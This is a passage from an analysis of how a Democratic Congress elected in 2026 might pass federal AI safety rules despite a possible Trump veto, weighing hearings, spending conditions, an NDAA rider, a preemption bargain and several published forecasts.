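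Still, 35 Republicans voted to override him on the pipeline. With 260 Democrats in the House, the same number would be more than enough to override a veto. Some of the 35 won't be in the next Congress, so other Republicans would have to take their place. A local water project is also an easier cause for a Republican to support than federal control of AI.

Congress overrode one of the ten vetoes Trump issued in his first term. The bill was the NDAA for fiscal 2021, which he rejected partly because it did not repeal a law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The House overrode him by 322–87 and the Senate by 81–13. Republicans were willing to defy him over a defence bill, but he had lost the presidential election and had only weeks left in office, whereas in 2027 he will have almost two years left.

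Congress rarely overrides a veto. It has overridden 112 of the 1,531 vetoed bills that presidents have returned to it since 1789, or about 7%. The figure leaves out bills that presidents signed only to avoid an override and the many bills that congressional leaders never sent to a president who had promised to veto them.

### Routes that don't need an override

Franzen (2026) points out in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that a Democratic Congress can challenge Trump through investigations, spending negotiations and nominations as well as ordinary legislation. Congress can use some of these routes without Trump's signature, but only those that need it can bind companies for long.

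**Hearings and subpoenas** are the quickest option, because committee chairs can start in January without Republican votes. Senator Ed Markey joked that Democrats would issue so many subpoenas they would need new forests, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), a summary of a column by the technology writer Casey Newton. An obvious target is the secret framework for reviewing frontier models. Companies can't hand over the document, since officials did not let them copy it, but their executives could testify about what it contained and what the government asked them to do.

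Administration officials may resist by claiming that a document is privileged, and the Justice Department, which answers to Trump, decides whether to prosecute an official who ignores a subpoena. A court case could last most of the next two years. Hearings can reveal a danger or embarrass a company, but they can't require anyone to test a model. They would probably affect legislation mainly by keeping AI in the news, which in Culpepper's account makes it harder for business to win.

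Nominations give the Senate a little more power. Democrats can refuse to confirm a senior Commerce official until the department publishes its procedures, and they need no Republican support to do it. Trump could respond by leaving an acting official in the job.

**Spending conditions** are better suited to stopping the administration than to regulating developers. Congress could, for example, bar the Justice Department from spending money on its AI Litigation Task Force, which would protect state laws from federal lawsuits. It could also pay for a larger testing programme. Trump would still have to sign the bill containing the condition, but a veto might shut down part of the government. The opponents of the supersonic airliner benefited from a similar deadline. But most spending conditions last only a year, and Democrats would have to be willing to accept some of the blame for a shutdown.

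**A must-pass bill** could carry binding duties on AI companies. Democrats will lead the committees that write the next NDAA, so the White House will have fewer allies among the negotiators than it had in 2018, when they dropped the ZTE ban. Democrats will still need four Republican senators, and Trump would have to decide whether to veto the whole defence bill over a testing requirement. He might, since he vetoed the NDAA in 2020. Democrats could then remove the AI provision and pass the rest, as Congress did with the plant-closing rule in 1988, or try to override the veto with the help of Republicans who want to save the defence bill. This route is also slow, because Congress usually finishes the NDAA in December.

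**A bargain over preemption** is the only route that offers Trump something he has repeatedly asked for. Invented numbers can illustrate why it might work and why it is hard. Suppose Democrats gain 10 points from strict federal duties and Trump loses 6. Trump gains 8 from overriding all state laws on frontier models, and Democrats lose 7. Trump gains only 1 from a federal minimum that lets states go further, and Democrats lose 1.

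| Bill | Trump | Democrats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict duties, no preemption | −6 | +10 | Veto |
| Strict duties, states can go further | −5 | +9 | Veto |
| Strict duties, full preemption | +2 | +3 | Both can accept |
| No duties, full preemption | +8 | −7 | Democrats block it |

On these numbers, Trahan's November plan would fail, but a version with full preemption could pass. If Democrats valued state laws at 11 points rather than 7, no bill in the table would satisfy both sides. Many Democrats may also prefer to wait for 2029, when another president might sign strict duties into law without asking for preemption in return.

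Before the election, LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* described an opening for such a bargain, because Republicans who wanted preemption needed seven Democratic senators to end debate. But it said the most likely outcome was that nothing would happen, because Congress was so polarised. With 44 senators, Republicans now need 16 Democrats. They can also no longer put preemption into a budget bill that avoids the 60-vote rule, because they will not control either chamber. To get one national standard, the industry therefore has to offer Democrats more than it did in 2025.

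### What forecasters expect

Lisa Klaassen, Kate Klonick and Athena Smith (2026), in the Lawfare article *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the election could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties with Europe, but they do not expect it to end the patchwork of state laws. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that many members want heavy regulation, but the president could veto it because his administration prefers a light touch. Londono therefore sees an opportunity for Congress to pass light rules that address the main concerns.

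Both forecasts allow for a federal law, but they differ over how much the new majority can do. The Lawfare article predicts that the majority will do more through oversight, which doesn't need Trump's signature, while Londono treats Trump's veto as a limit that should push Congress towards milder rules. Londono is probably right about the limit, but his forecast is also what Cato wants, and Democrats don't have to accept a weak bill. They could pass a strict one, let Trump veto it and campaign on the veto in 2028.

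Shakeel Hashim is much more optimistic in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), written for Transformer the day after the election. He predicted that a bill with tough safety standards and compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models would pass in the first months of 2027. He thought Trump might sign it because Trump hates losing and could replace the advisers who had given him bad advice. Another reason was that AI companies would soften their opposition, since they have to prepare for a possible Democratic president.

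Hashim's figure of four Republican senators is correct for the vote to end debate, and OpenAI's support for the Illinois law fits his expectation about companies. The evidence for his prediction about Trump is weaker. Trump still publicly opposed robust regulation two weeks later, and his one major reversal on frontier models was an order he could revoke.

Markets also reacted to the election, with technology shares losing $2.5 trillion in the following days, according to the Lawfare article. This is weak evidence that investors expected rules on models, because Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs was warning at the same time that temporary bans could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data centre capacity.

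Newton's column cites social media regulation as a less encouraging precedent. Many legislators promised it after the 2016 election, but Congress never passed meaningful rules and left the matter largely to judges and juries. Democrats controlled the House, the Senate and the White House for two of those years, but they will not control all three in 2027.
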